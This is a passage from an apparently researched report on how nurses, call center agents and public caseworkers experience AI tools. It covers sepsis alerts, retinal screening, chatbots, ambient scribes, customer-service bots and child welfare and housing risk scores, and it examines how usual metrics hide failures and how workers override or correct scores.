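Unlike the breast radiologists, nurses often cannot set a result aside. In *AI enters the exam room* (Scientific American, 2026), Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false alarms. He said hospital policy still requires staff to assess every one, which takes nurses away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser said that it tests its systems rigorously and that care teams make the decisions.

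The same article describes a case involving Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada. He was helping in an emergency department when the computer flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for sepsis. The nurse in charge told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and refused, because her failing kidneys might not cope with the fluid and it could end up in her lungs. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The alert may well have been right about sepsis, but the standard response to it was dangerous for this patient. A review that checked only the alert's accuracy would have missed that problem. The hospital would not comment.

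In 2023, UC Davis Health in California introduced the BioButton in its bone marrow transplant unit. The hospital called the device, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, "transformational". Before the rollout, Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a representative of the California Nurses Association, used a clause in the union's contract to request formal talks. Nurses wanted to know how the device would work on different body types and how fast they had to respond to an alert. Beebe says leadership had few clear answers and treated the questions as resistance to technology.

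Managers told the nurses that the device could help catch hemorrhagic strokes early. Beebe objected that changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing come late in such a stroke. The early signs are slurred speech, poor balance or trouble waking the patient, and the BioButton measured none of them. Once the device was in use, she found its alerts "vague" because they reported a change in vital signs without specifics. She often followed them up and found nothing.

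The hospital dropped the BioButton after about a year. Beebe says nurses were identifying the sickest patients faster than the device did. UC Davis told Scientific American that it had tested the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and that the alerts offered no clear advantage. The two explanations are compatible, but the hospital did not mention the nurses' objections in its statement, so it is unclear whether the talks had any influence. Beebe's account is that of one nurse, who was also speaking as a union representative.

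### Good trials and ordinary conditions

Google's eye-screening system and a chatbot at a hospital in Southeast Asia both looked good in early tests but later had problems that those tests had not covered.

The Google system looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. The South China Morning Post's *Google launches AI health service in Thailand* reported that a joint study with a Thai hospital had found the system 95 percent accurate, against 74 percent for opticians or eye doctors. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. The visits took place over eight months, according to Beede's account for Google, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

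Google's AI for detecting diabetic blindness was trained on high-resolution images, but nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light. Engadget reported in *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* that the system rejected more than a fifth of their pictures. Those patients had to come back, which was hard for anyone who could not take another day off work. Each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload over a slow connection, limiting how many people a clinic could screen in a day. Nurses sometimes lost more time retaking or editing a picture, hoping the system would accept it.

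Rejecting a blurred picture is sensible, because a guess could miss a disease. But accuracy on clear pictures doesn't measure what happens to the patients whose pictures the system rejects. Suppose that 100 patients have one picture each, and the system rejects 21 and is right about 95 percent of the rest. Only about 75 patients go home with a correct answer, even though the system is as accurate as advertised.

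The problem has also appeared in other years and outside Thailand. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) describes a later Thai study in which a deep learning system matched retina specialists but rejected between 8 and 39 percent of images. In an American study covered by MDedge, 42.5 percent of retinal photographs from primary care were unusable, compared with 14.5 percent from specialty clinics, which employed a trained photographer. In Thailand, at least, the developer learned of the problem because it had sent its own researchers to observe. Google has since reported more than 600,000 screenings with the model worldwide.

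*Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation* (Yeow, 2026) describes a chatbot, which it calls ChatAI, at a government-run hospital with about 2,000 beds. Staff could use it on their phones to look up rosters, drug information and guidelines. Yeow's team interviewed 16 people, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and members of the hospital's innovation team, and read the minutes of 19 meetings. In a pilot in the emergency department, the chatbot cut the time needed to find roster information from 2–3 minutes to 5–10 seconds. Leadership approved a wider rollout, which began in December 2023, but cautiously bought only 1,000 licenses for 6,000 staff.

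Many of the first chatbot licenses went to senior doctors, who could already find the information on their office computers. People in each department had to keep the chatbot up to date on top of their other jobs, with no obvious benefit to themselves. When the pharmacy converted its spreadsheets to PDF files, the chatbot could no longer answer questions from them and sent the file instead. The innovation team noticed that use was low and gave licenses to junior doctors and nurses who spent the day moving around the building, and activations and queries then rose fourfold.

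Then the hospital replaced its system for rosters, which were what people looked up most. The innovation team knew about the change and tried to connect the chatbot to the new system, but that system had no tool for doing so and security rules forbade the link. Staff could no longer rely on the chatbot to tell them whom to call, and many switched to the new roster app. Around the same time, the agency that ran the hospital's IT began to vet every upload, which slowed other updates. Management shut the chatbot down in February 2025 after a review of costs and benefits.

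So the people running the chatbot knew what was wrong, but they had no authority over the roster system or the security rules. A nurse who reported ringing the wrong doctor would have told them nothing new. Yeow's team asked the innovation team to check its interpretation, which makes its account of the order of events more reliable but may also have softened any criticism of the innovation team.

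### Ambient scribes

Leaders expect ambient scribes to save time and reduce burnout. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, followed a pilot in the English Midlands between May and September 2025, in which the regional health organisation tested a scribe that writes directly into the patient's record. They interviewed 45 people, including clinicians, managers and suppliers, and observed 16 hours of consultations. Many clinicians were already using separate scribes informally and pasting the results into the record by hand.

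Clinicians could often pay more attention to the patient when they didn't have to type, but they had to change how they talked, saying their reasoning aloud so the scribe could capture it. Some of the notes were generic and lacked the personal tone and small details that help a doctor remember a patient. An audit that looked only for errors would probably miss that loss, since every sentence in such a note can be correct. The follow-up interviews took place only a few weeks after the primary care staff in the pilot started using the scribe. These staff described themselves as confident with technology and open to AI, so less willing users may have a harder time.

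The time savings look real but smaller than the early publicity suggested. *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) cites a review of 23 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation work, though the studies differed widely and their methods were generally weak. Other studies found savings ranging from almost nothing to 22 minutes a day. "What's the return on investment of saving six minutes per day?" Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asked Scientific American.

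Much of this research concerns doctors' notes. In *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* (2026), a nurse thought a scribe would "help the doctors", whose notes contained too much copied text. One doctor would use it only if the summaries needed little editing.

*Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports* (2026) describes a scribe that SingHealth, a health group in Singapore, built for nursing supervisors who investigate safety incidents. The draft keeps a visible reminder wherever important safety information is missing. A similar reminder about allergies would have helped the doctor in the invented clinic, who approved a note because nothing on the page looked wrong. But the SingHealth tool is for the supervisor's final report and does not help a bedside nurse decide whether to report an incident.

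### Tools that users welcomed

Duke's nurses found Sepsis Watch easy to use and more accurate than their previous warning score, and some enjoyed the detective work. At Urbanside, a senior lung radiologist called the scan tool "mission-critical" and said that working without one at a previous hospital had seemed "the worst thing ever".

At Mount Sinai in New York, critical care doctor Bojana Milekic went to check on a 74-year-old man because a program's risk score had flagged him. She found a kinked chest tube that was trapping fluid, moved it, and his breathing steadied. She told Verma, for *Hospital bosses love AI. Doctors and nurses are worried* (2023), that this might not have happened without the program. The program also ranked a heart patient among the sickest on the ward, but Milekic found her eating a sandwich. Checking that false alarm took a short visit, and Milekic was free to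 look at the patient and decide for herself, whereas Hart had received an order.

Another Mount Sinai tool predicts which patients will develop bedsores. A wound-care nurse proposed it and now trains her colleagues to use it. Robbie Freeman, an executive who used to be a bedside nurse, told Scientific American that many staff use the tool. In 2023 he told Verma that the hardest part of getting AI into hospitals was the doctors and nurses. The bedsore tool suggests that staff are easier to persuade when the idea comes from one of them.

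Showing clinicians the reasons for an alert also helps. The American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* describes an alert that clinicians were much more likely to act on than earlier ones. The alert's developers thought this was because it showed what had triggered each warning.

A favorable number from leadership is weak evidence that staff welcome a tool. Mount Sinai's heart clinic uses an AI agent called Sofiya to phone patients before a procedure, and the clinic's director says it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. Denash Forbes, a nurse at the hospital for 37 years, told the New York City Council that nurses still have to check Sofiya's work. It is not clear whether the 200 hours account for the time spent checking.

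### How leadership found out, and what one hospital cannot show

In these cases, leadership or the developer mostly learned of problems through something other than a failure report. At Duke and in Thailand, the people who had built the systems asked the users. UC Davis compared the BioButton with its existing monitors, and the chatbot team counted queries. A hospital that did none of this would depend on staff to report problems and on someone to pass those reports on. The studies provide little evidence of how well that works, because in most of them a researcher was there to listen.

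Much of the extra work also fell to people who had not chosen the system. The usual measures of success, such as accuracy or the number of users, left that work out.

Shah advises asking nurses first and believing the nurse if a nurse and a doctor disagree. That would have been risky at Duke, where each group saw only part of what the system did. The nurses trusted the score, while a doctor remembered the patients it had missed.

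A study of one hospital also cannot show how common a problem is. Duke built Sepsis Watch for its own emergency department, and Elish told Hao that you can't develop a tool in one place and then roll it out somewhere else. Findings about the tool may not apply elsewhere either. Both Duke and Urbanside are well-resourced teaching hospitals, and Lebovitz and colleagues expect that hospitals with fewer resources will be more likely to accept or ignore AI results without much thought. Testing at many sites can answer questions that interviews cannot. For example, outside evaluations found Epic's widely used sepsis model much less accurate than Epic had advertised.

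Interviews cannot provide a failure rate either. The doctor who remembered two missed patients at Duke could not have known how many others the model had assessed correctly. To judge whether two is a lot, somebody would need to know how many times the model was used.

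## What have studies in call centers found?

Call center software logs every call and chat, which provides the counts that the hospital studies lacked. A manager can look up how many customers an AI system dealt with, how long each conversation took and how often a human agent had to step in. But a customer the system failed can look the same in these figures as one it helped.

### What the usual figures hide

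Companies often judge a chatbot by its containment rate, the share of customers it keeps away from human agents. In an invented example, 100 people ask a shop's chatbot about being charged twice. The chatbot solves the problem for 55 of them, 25 ask for a human agent, and 20 give up. The containment rate is 75 percent because it includes the 20 who gave up. If the shop counts every conversation without a transfer as "resolved", it overstates its successes by more than a third.

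Counting repeat contacts catches some of these people. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed support chats on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. After 43 percent of those chats, customers came back about the same problem within seven days. But this count also misses customers who give up for good. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the consultancy Gartner (2026), only 27 percent were willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience, so the fact that a customer didn't return is poor evidence that the chatbot helped. Satisfaction scores similarly miss customers who don't rate their chats, and Taobao's customers rated 17 percent of theirs.

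Average handling time is how long an agent spends on each call or chat, often including the notes afterwards. A low figure can mean quick answers or rushed customers. Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 call center workers in Britain and Greece in 2022 and early 2023 for *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*. One worker at the British telecoms company BT said agents hurried customers because they knew a call was running long. She remembered an older colleague who was slower because he listened to the customer before starting on the case, and the company eventually managed him out. A worker in Greece said of the job, "you are meant to please the system". The researchers found many of the interviewees through union contacts, but several workers thought the supervisor mattered more than the technology, because some supervisors enforced targets to the minute and others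 were lenient.

Quality scores grade how an agent handled a call, including tone, accuracy and whether the agent followed the script. They can record an AI system's mistake as the agent's. Ameenah Salaam, secretary-treasurer of the Communications Workers of America, a union that represents call center staff, told US senators about this problem in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*. Agents had told the union that automated scripts often recommended wrong solutions that might break company policy, and that agents could be disciplined for following the scripts. Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings* describes employers who used AI assessments of calls only for coaching, which let workers judge for themselves whether the advice made sense. Other employers used the assessments in performance reviews, where that context was often lost.

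### An assistant that helped new agents most

AI tools can still work well in call centers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found large gains from an AI assistant at an American company that sells business software. The company's support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small businesses by chat. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, and they could use, edit or ignore them.

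The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had a limited budget and only two people to run the training. Agents in the same team therefore got access at different times. The economists had data on 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received the assistant. They compared the change in each agent's work after getting the assistant with the change over the same months among agents who still didn't have it. This accounts for permanent differences between agents and for events that affected everyone, such as tax season. The method is weaker than a full randomised trial because managers chose who went first, but a small randomised pilot and several other checks gave similar results.

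Agents resolved an average of 15 percent more problems per hour, up about 0.3 from just under two. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of chats resolved hardly changed, so the extra speed does not seem to have come from dismissing customers. Customers were also more polite, and fewer new agents quit.

Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 percent more problems per hour, a far larger gain than the average. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The developer had given extra weight to top performers' chats when it trained the model, so newcomers were in effect borrowing their colleagues' methods. Agents kept some of this gain when the assistant went down, still working faster than they had before they got it.

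The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell a little, yet they followed the suggestions more closely over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if top agents contribute fewer answers of their own, later versions of the model will have less to learn from when new problems come up. Alibaba's experience with a different assistant, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), also suggests that such tools can disrupt how top performers work.

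Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data might miss quality problems because some of the company's subcontractors did not consistently collect quality data. The 15 percent figure therefore comes from a smaller group of agents than the figures for speed. Agents received no training on the tool after a three-hour session, and the developer's small product team could not support the thousands of people using it. An agent who kept seeing the same bad suggestion could ignore it, but probably had few people to tell.

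### Correcting the form

An AI assistant transcribed calls and filled in forms for agents at a power utility's call center in Guangxi, southern China, but the agents still had to correct much of what it wrote. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) spent a week there and interviewed 13 agents for *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*.

The assistant's transcript appeared about a second after the customer spoke, and agents used it to check addresses and ID numbers that customers had said quickly. One agent whose headset broke continued the call by reading the customer's words on the screen. But the assistant had trouble with strong accents and Cantonese, split phone numbers into pieces, and sometimes stopped transcribing after 10 or 15 minutes of a half-hour call. It also labeled customers' emotions, but most agents ignored the labels, and one said they were based only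 on volume.

The forms caused more work because the assistant wrote long descriptions in ordinary language, while the utility wanted short ones in its own standard terms. One team leader said she might have finished sooner by typing the description herself than by trimming the draft. The system also used the customer's address to choose which power supply unit would get the job. She said "there will be many errors" if agents accept its suggestions without checking.

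The assistant saved agents some typing and remembering but added checking and deleting. Managers could easily overlook this added work, because the corrections end up in a finished form that looks like a success. Qin and colleagues did not measure the time saved or added, so their interviews cannot show whether agents gained or lost time overall. Some of the researchers also work for the utility.

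### Monitoring, unions and who gets heard

Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University and Sean O'Brady of McMaster University have studied call centers for years, often with the CWA. In *AI in contact centers* (2023), they and their colleagues describe two broad uses of AI. Some tools serve customers or do back-office tasks, while others monitor, coach and schedule staff.

This difference also appeared in a 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 CWA call center members, which the union conducted with the two universities. Most said that automated feedback tools worsened their stress, and similar shares said these tools did not make work fairer or easier or improve customer service. But tools that helped agents find product information, or helped with training, had a positive effect on job satisfaction. The software company's assistant was this second kind of tool.

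The CWA has an interest in such results because it bargains for limits on monitoring and lobbies for new laws. It recruited members for one survey with Doellgast and O'Brady under the heading *Activist Alert! Help Fight AI*, telling them that their answers would help it "bargain more effectively". People who respond to such an appeal may be unhappier than their colleagues. When a local union officer later testified to Congress, the CWA published an excerpt that gave the survey's negative findings and left out the positive ones. The survey is good evidence of what many union members object to, but it can't show how common those objections are in call centers without a union, or that the tools caused the stress.

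Doellgast and O'Brady also argue that unions help managers find out what is going wrong. In Isaacs (2026), *Angry callers, complex calls*, O'Brady says a union can pool what agents notice about a technology and pass it on, while managers of a frightened workforce without protections will not get that information. He says AI has increased the risk to agents because an employer who wants to dismiss someone can now search transcripts of their calls for every mistake. Some unions have won limits on this. One agreement forbids keyword searches to track calls, and in cases his team examined in Germany and Italy, employers could monitor teams but not individuals.

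Such limits are easier to win in some places than others. In *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) compared negotiations on several continents and found them more effective where employers could not easily escape their obligations by moving the work elsewhere, where workers had support for a collective voice, and where unions also stood up for workers outside their usual membership. All their cases involved worker representatives, though, so they offer little evidence about companies that hear from staff without a union.

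### The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. The bank planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reported that the bot sorted incoming calls and that the bank claimed it had reduced call numbers by 2,000 a week.

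According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, staff told the union that calls were rising, not falling, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union said the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

Crozier (2025) reported in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* that on August 21, after a three-week review, the bank said it would keep the 45 roles. The bank told Information Age that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that it had apologised. The workers could stay, move to another job at the bank or leave with a payout. The union said management had admitted it didn't properly consider that the rise in calls would continue for several months.

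The bank and its staff could both have been right about the calls. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the bank's contact center took about 50,000 phone calls a day in 2026. If it was about as busy in 2025, a drop of 2,000 calls a week would have been less than 1 percent of the total, and even a small rise in demand would have cancelled it out. A bank can't tell from the number of calls a bot removes how many people it needs to answer the rest. The agents knew the phones were busier, but the bank reversed its decision only after their union took it to a tribunal.

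The bank continued to automate, and by 2026 it had a new system, built with Microsoft, for more than two million conversations a month. Simple questions go to a chatbot, fraud disputes follow a fixed procedure, and customers whose language suggests they are vulnerable go to a human specialist, who also receives a summary of the conversation. Tarre reports the bank's figure that in May 2026, 84.6 percent of self-service messaging conversations were "resolved end to end" without leaving the messaging channel. The rules for bringing in a person are sensible and the figure looks good, but Tarre does not report how the bank decides that a conversation is resolved, or where it counts customers who give up.

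### Taking over from a bot

Wang and colleagues offer better evidence that AI agents can handle routine work, and show what happens to the people who take over when the agents can't. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly gave 302 of 647 Taobao support workers an AI agent for simple, standard inquiries. The workers supervised it while answering other customers themselves. Chats of the type the AI agent could handle became 16.8 percent shorter, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, but ratings of these chats fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

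Overall ratings did not change significantly. Simple inquiries made up only about 6 percent of all chats, so a fall of 0.41 in that group would lower the overall average by roughly 0.02. Ratings for the other chats rose slightly, apparently because workers had more attention to give them. The day after the experiment ended, Alibaba gave the AI agent to everyone.

The AI agent began 11,069 chats and finished 35 percent of them alone. When software detected that an inquiry was beyond the AI agent and called in a worker, customers were about as satisfied as those who had dealt only with a person. But when the software called in a worker because the customer was already frustrated, chats took 41 percent longer than similar chats handled entirely by people, and ratings were 0.93 points lower. Workers also sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other takeovers. Wang and colleagues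 suggest the workers had stopped believing they could rescue the conversation.

Some of that gap would exist without any AI, because the researchers compared chats in which customers had become angry with chats that were similar at the start. Pay may also have contributed, since Alibaba appears to have paid workers per chat for simple inquiries, so they earned nothing extra for a long attempt to win back an angry customer.

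An agent hears about the bot's failure as a complaint, often from a customer who has already explained the problem twice, and the customer's rating may count against her. Her average handling time rises even if every bot works perfectly. Suppose a call center gets 60 calls that take two minutes and 40 that take ten. The average is 5.2 minutes. If a bot takes over the short calls, the agents' average rises to ten minutes, although nobody is working more slowly.

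An agent may also have nowhere to record what went wrong. Taobao workers took over 1,362 chats on their own judgment before the software raised an alarm, and the customers in these chats were less unhappy than those whose frustration had set off the alarm. Alibaba's data did not classify these takeovers as technical or emotional, so the researchers had to read the chats to get an idea of the reasons. At the Guangxi utility, the form's fields included the customer's name, address, meter number and reason for calling. An agent could enter a power cut as the reason, but the form had no obvious place for a wrong answer from a bot. She might add it to her notes if she has time, but one worker in Greece told Dencik and colleagues that he had to take the next call while still writing up the last one.

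## What have studies in public agencies found?

A family under investigation for neglect cannot choose another child welfare department, while a customer who gives up on a company's chatbot can often go to another company. An agency's decisions also carry legal force. The agency can send an investigator to someone's home, cut a benefit or demand money back, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did over welfare debts that many people did not owe. Caseworkers seldom see the contract for a system they use, so they may not know what the supplier promised or who has to fix a fault.

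*AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025), a review of existing evidence for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, describes cases from Idaho and Arkansas. Both states used algorithms to calculate how many hours of home care disabled people could get through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The algorithms cut some people's hours drastically without explanation. Idaho had built its own software but at first refused to explain it, calling it a trade secret. Arkansas used an algorithm from an outside nonprofit. The people who lost care had to sue, and courts eventually ruled both programs illegal, but the plaintiffs still had little idea how the algorithms had calculated their hours.

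### A risk score for child welfare calls

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The county Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) traces the tool to 2014, when the county chose a team from Auckland University of Technology to help it make better use of its existing data. Screeners who answer the child abuse hotline work under time pressure and struggle to search a family's records systematically. The tool automatically draws on hundreds of facts from those records.

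The tool estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years of a report, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). When a teacher or relative calls in a report, a screener takes the details, looks up the family and runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20. The screener then recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. A score of 18 or more normally means an investigation, and a supervisor who disagrees must explain the override in writing.

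Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, report on about 37 hours of observation and interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors. These workers relied most on the allegation and on what they learned over the phone. In one case, the father's records seemed to have raised the tool's score, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode it. In another, the score was low, but staff ordered an investigation because the caller had described worrying behavior by a relative whose visit the tool could not have taken into account.

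Screeners also wanted to know whether the child was safe now, but the tool's forecast covers the next two years. One supervisor said a teenager reported only for skipping school could get a high score because of the family's history. In 2018, a deputy director said screeners focused on the immediate allegation because they did not trust the score, much as the leaders in the 2024 interviews spoke of "convincing" staff. But some screeners objected to using a long-term forecast for this decision at all, however accurate it was. Others thought the forecast could add something but did not know how to combine it with their own judgment.

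### What the county did not tell its screeners

The people who designed and ran the tool told staff little about how it worked because they feared that screeners who understood it would change what they entered to get the score they wanted. Yet the county published detailed documentation online, so a member of the public could learn more about the model than a screener learned in training.

Staff experimented with the tool instead. They bet on what a score would be, and some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person affected the score. One screener compared using the tool to religious faith. The same screener insisted that the allegations didn't affect the score, then reran an old case with new allegations and saw the score rise.

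Secrecy did not entirely prevent the behavior that the county feared. One participant believed that the type of allegation affected the score and was reluctant to enter too many allegations in case they raised it unfairly. This worker was still adjusting the data to influence the score, but with less knowledge of the effect.

### Pressure to agree with the score

An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode high scores. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but several workers felt they had exceeded one in some months. Some workers sometimes went along with a score against their own judgment. "You don't want to be accused of not using the tool," one supervisor said. Caseworkers then had to investigate the families in those cases without seeing the score. Some complained to a supervisor, who found it hard to explain the decision.

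The written explanation for an override was partly meant to tell the county about possible errors. Staff found it tedious and rarely heard back. The replies they did get usually seemed to defend the score. "We are told why we're wrong," one said. Some gave up, and workers thought they disagreed with the tool less often than before. A manager who saw overrides falling could easily have concluded that staff trusted the tool more.

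Kawakami and colleagues heard only the workers' side of these exchanges. The county had acted on at least one complaint. In 2018, it added the type of allegation to the model because workers wanted the score to reflect the current report. The researchers praise the county for letting outsiders watch its staff at work, which few agencies do.

The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection* presents the tool as an example of human-centred design and attributes part of its success to the agency's leadership. The centre belongs to the university whose team the county chose, so it has an interest in presenting the tool favourably. Its account and the screeners' can still both be true, because a county can consult widely while designing a tool and explain very little to the staff who later use it.

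GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) also reports that workers' overrides reduced the racial disparities in the tool's recommendations, whether or not workers intended this. This is a good reason to let staff disagree with the score. The finding does not show that the tool made the county less fair, because that depends on how screeners treated Black and white families before they had the tool.

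### A score for scarce housing

Another American county says it can house fewer than half of its homeless people and families in the homes that become available. It used to rank applicants with a long questionnaire that asked, for example, whether they had exchanged sex for money. The county worried that people would not answer such questions accurately and that answering would make them relive painful experiences. It worked with outside researchers on an algorithm that uses government records instead.

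In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) call the system by a pseudonym, the Housing Allocation Algorithm. It predicts three outcomes for a person who stays homeless for another 12 months: more than four emergency room visits, at least one psychiatric hospital stay paid for by Medicaid, and at least one jail booking. The person's score, from 1 to 10, determines which housing waitlist they join.

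The researchers met four county workers, five staff members of nonprofit services and 12 people who were or had been homeless. They used comic strips to explain eight parts of the system, such as its data and its purpose. At each step they asked what the participant would do, then revealed what the county had done.

Workers described scores they thought were dangerously low. One man with schizophrenia had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored three. Another worker pointed out that someone who used to visit the emergency room every week might stop because he had moved into a tent, even though his health was probably worse. Some people avoid hospitals after being treated badly there, and participants said that free clinics and medical outreach teams do not keep the records the algorithm would need.

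The county let workers use an alternative assessment, based on the old questionnaire, when they thought a score did not reflect someone's needs, but one worker said "we're really not supposed to do that". Workers could also ask the county to prioritise someone as an exception, though each request took a lot of effort. When a score qualified an applicant for nothing, the same worker had to tell them, and felt that "we're both helpless in that situation".

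This worker's supervisor said that the developers had told him not to ask "what's in the sausage". Here too, the county had published detailed technical reports, which the researchers used to draw their comics. After seeing the comics, the worker expected to be more open with applicants about what their scores meant.

Staff had also lost an earlier way of raising problems. A nonprofit worker said that services used to discuss with the county, at least once a year, which questions the questionnaire should include, but that these conversations stopped when the algorithm was introduced. County workers said many people in the county doubted that anyone without AI expertise could say anything useful about the algorithm. Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* that overconfidence in AI and too little confidence in workers' expertise contribute to AI failures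 in jobs that society has long dismissed as "women's work", including social work.

The old questionnaire had faults, though. One participant who had experienced homelessness said, "I'm a really good test taker. That's how I got in." The interviews also don't show whether the algorithm or the questionnaire was better at finding the people in most danger. The county would need to know that before going back to the questionnaire.

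### Workers' own efforts to document and soften failures

Members of the local homeless community later approached two researchers about the algorithm's failures, which led to the study *AI Failure Cards* (Tang, Zhi and colleagues, 2024). Two local service providers joined as co-authors and collected 45 accounts of how the system had harmed people. The team sorted these into seven types of failure, such as misleading stand-ins for need, training data that did not match the people being scored, and no way to contest a score. To protect privacy, they turned each type into an invented story on a comic-strip card.

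They then discussed the cards with 22 people, including eight frontline workers and service providers. These workers had already found ways to soften the effects of a low score. Some looked for other services for the person. Instead of saying "you're not qualified", one said that too many people were waiting. That is kinder, but the applicant may not realise there is a score to challenge.

Staff also raised scores they doubted at the county's regular case conferences, where workers from different services discuss individual cases. The conferences gave workers a way to question one person's place on a waitlist, but they did not describe this leading to changes in the algorithm. A small group wrote its own assessment, with questions meant to identify people who never go to the emergency room but might be at risk of an overdose. They hoped to use it to challenge scores and refer people to the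 county.

The 45 accounts can reveal how the system might fail but not how often it does, because the two providers found them through their own contacts and were looking for harm. Carnegie Mellon University's *CommunityAI* describes follow-up work on "AI Risk Reports", which would let communities evaluate AI systems in social services.

### What shelter staff write down

An algorithm that reads government records also depends on how frontline staff fill them in. For *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 31 staff in Toronto's homelessness services and observed 21 for about 60 hours. The city's intake tool is a set of standard questions and checks, and the city does not present it as AI. But other Canadian cities are adopting predictive models that use records like the ones it produces.

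Many clients distrust shelters and do not want to answer intrusive questions. Staff have limited time and resources, so they use their own judgment about what to ask and record, and they update the file as they get to know the person. Suppose a woman says nothing about a violent partner on her first night but tells a shelter worker a month later. A model run on her file that first night will underestimate her risk. If its developers test it only on completed files, they may never notice the problem.

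Workers can also hide a failure when they correct it. Moon and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which staff who disagreed with a client's risk score sometimes reassessed the client to justify placing them in a particular service. The client gets help, but the file contains a score that appears to match the worker's judgment.

### Intermediaries who rewrote predictions

*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) is a 31-month study of a crime prediction system in the Dutch police. Intelligence officers translated the system's output for the police managers who were supposed to act on it. At first the officers passed the predictions on unchanged. Later they began to interpret them, and eventually they chose what to pass on and substituted their own judgments, although they could not see how the algorithm worked either.

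Duke's nurses also filtered a score before doctors heard about it, but they told doctors that a model had flagged the patient. If an intelligence officer replaces a prediction with a hunch, a police officer who finds a quiet street may wrongly blame the algorithm, while a good hunch can hide a bad prediction. To know whether such a system works, leaders would have to keep the original output and compare it with what the intermediaries passed on.

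### Which errors did anyone confirm?

Journalists confirmed mistakes in New York City's chatbot for businesses by asking it legal questions. When they asked whether an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, it answered yes, which Shorey notes is illegal under federal law. A risk score is much harder to check because it is a probability. Suppose a tool correctly gives each of 100 children a 40 percent chance of being removed from home. About 60 of them will stay at home, and a screener who hears about one of those children may think the tool was wrong.

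The child welfare and housing studies mostly record what workers believed. Some of those beliefs can be compared with documentation, but others are only one person's account.

| What workers saw or believed | What is known | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated reports raise a child's score, even when feuding parents make them | Past reports do raise it. Whether the scores were too high for these families is unconfirmed | Kawakami and colleagues |
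| The more people in a case, the higher the score | True for parents, victims and alleged perpetrators. A larger number of children lowers it | Kawakami and colleagues |
| Receiving public assistance raises the score | The model stopped using welfare records in November 2018 | Kawakami and colleagues |
| A score fell from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data | One supervisor's account, with no confirmed cause | Kawakami and colleagues |
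| A man with schizophrenia in abandoned houses scored too low for housing | One worker's account, which the study did not test | Kuo and colleagues |
| The housing algorithm harmed people in 45 cases | Accounts from the community, which the study calls "perceived" failures | Tang and colleagues |

Workers were right about much of the child welfare model, even without training. The county could have corrected their mistakes by explaining what was already in its public documents. Their doubts about individual scores would take more work to resolve, because someone would have to check the data behind each score and follow what happened to many similar families.

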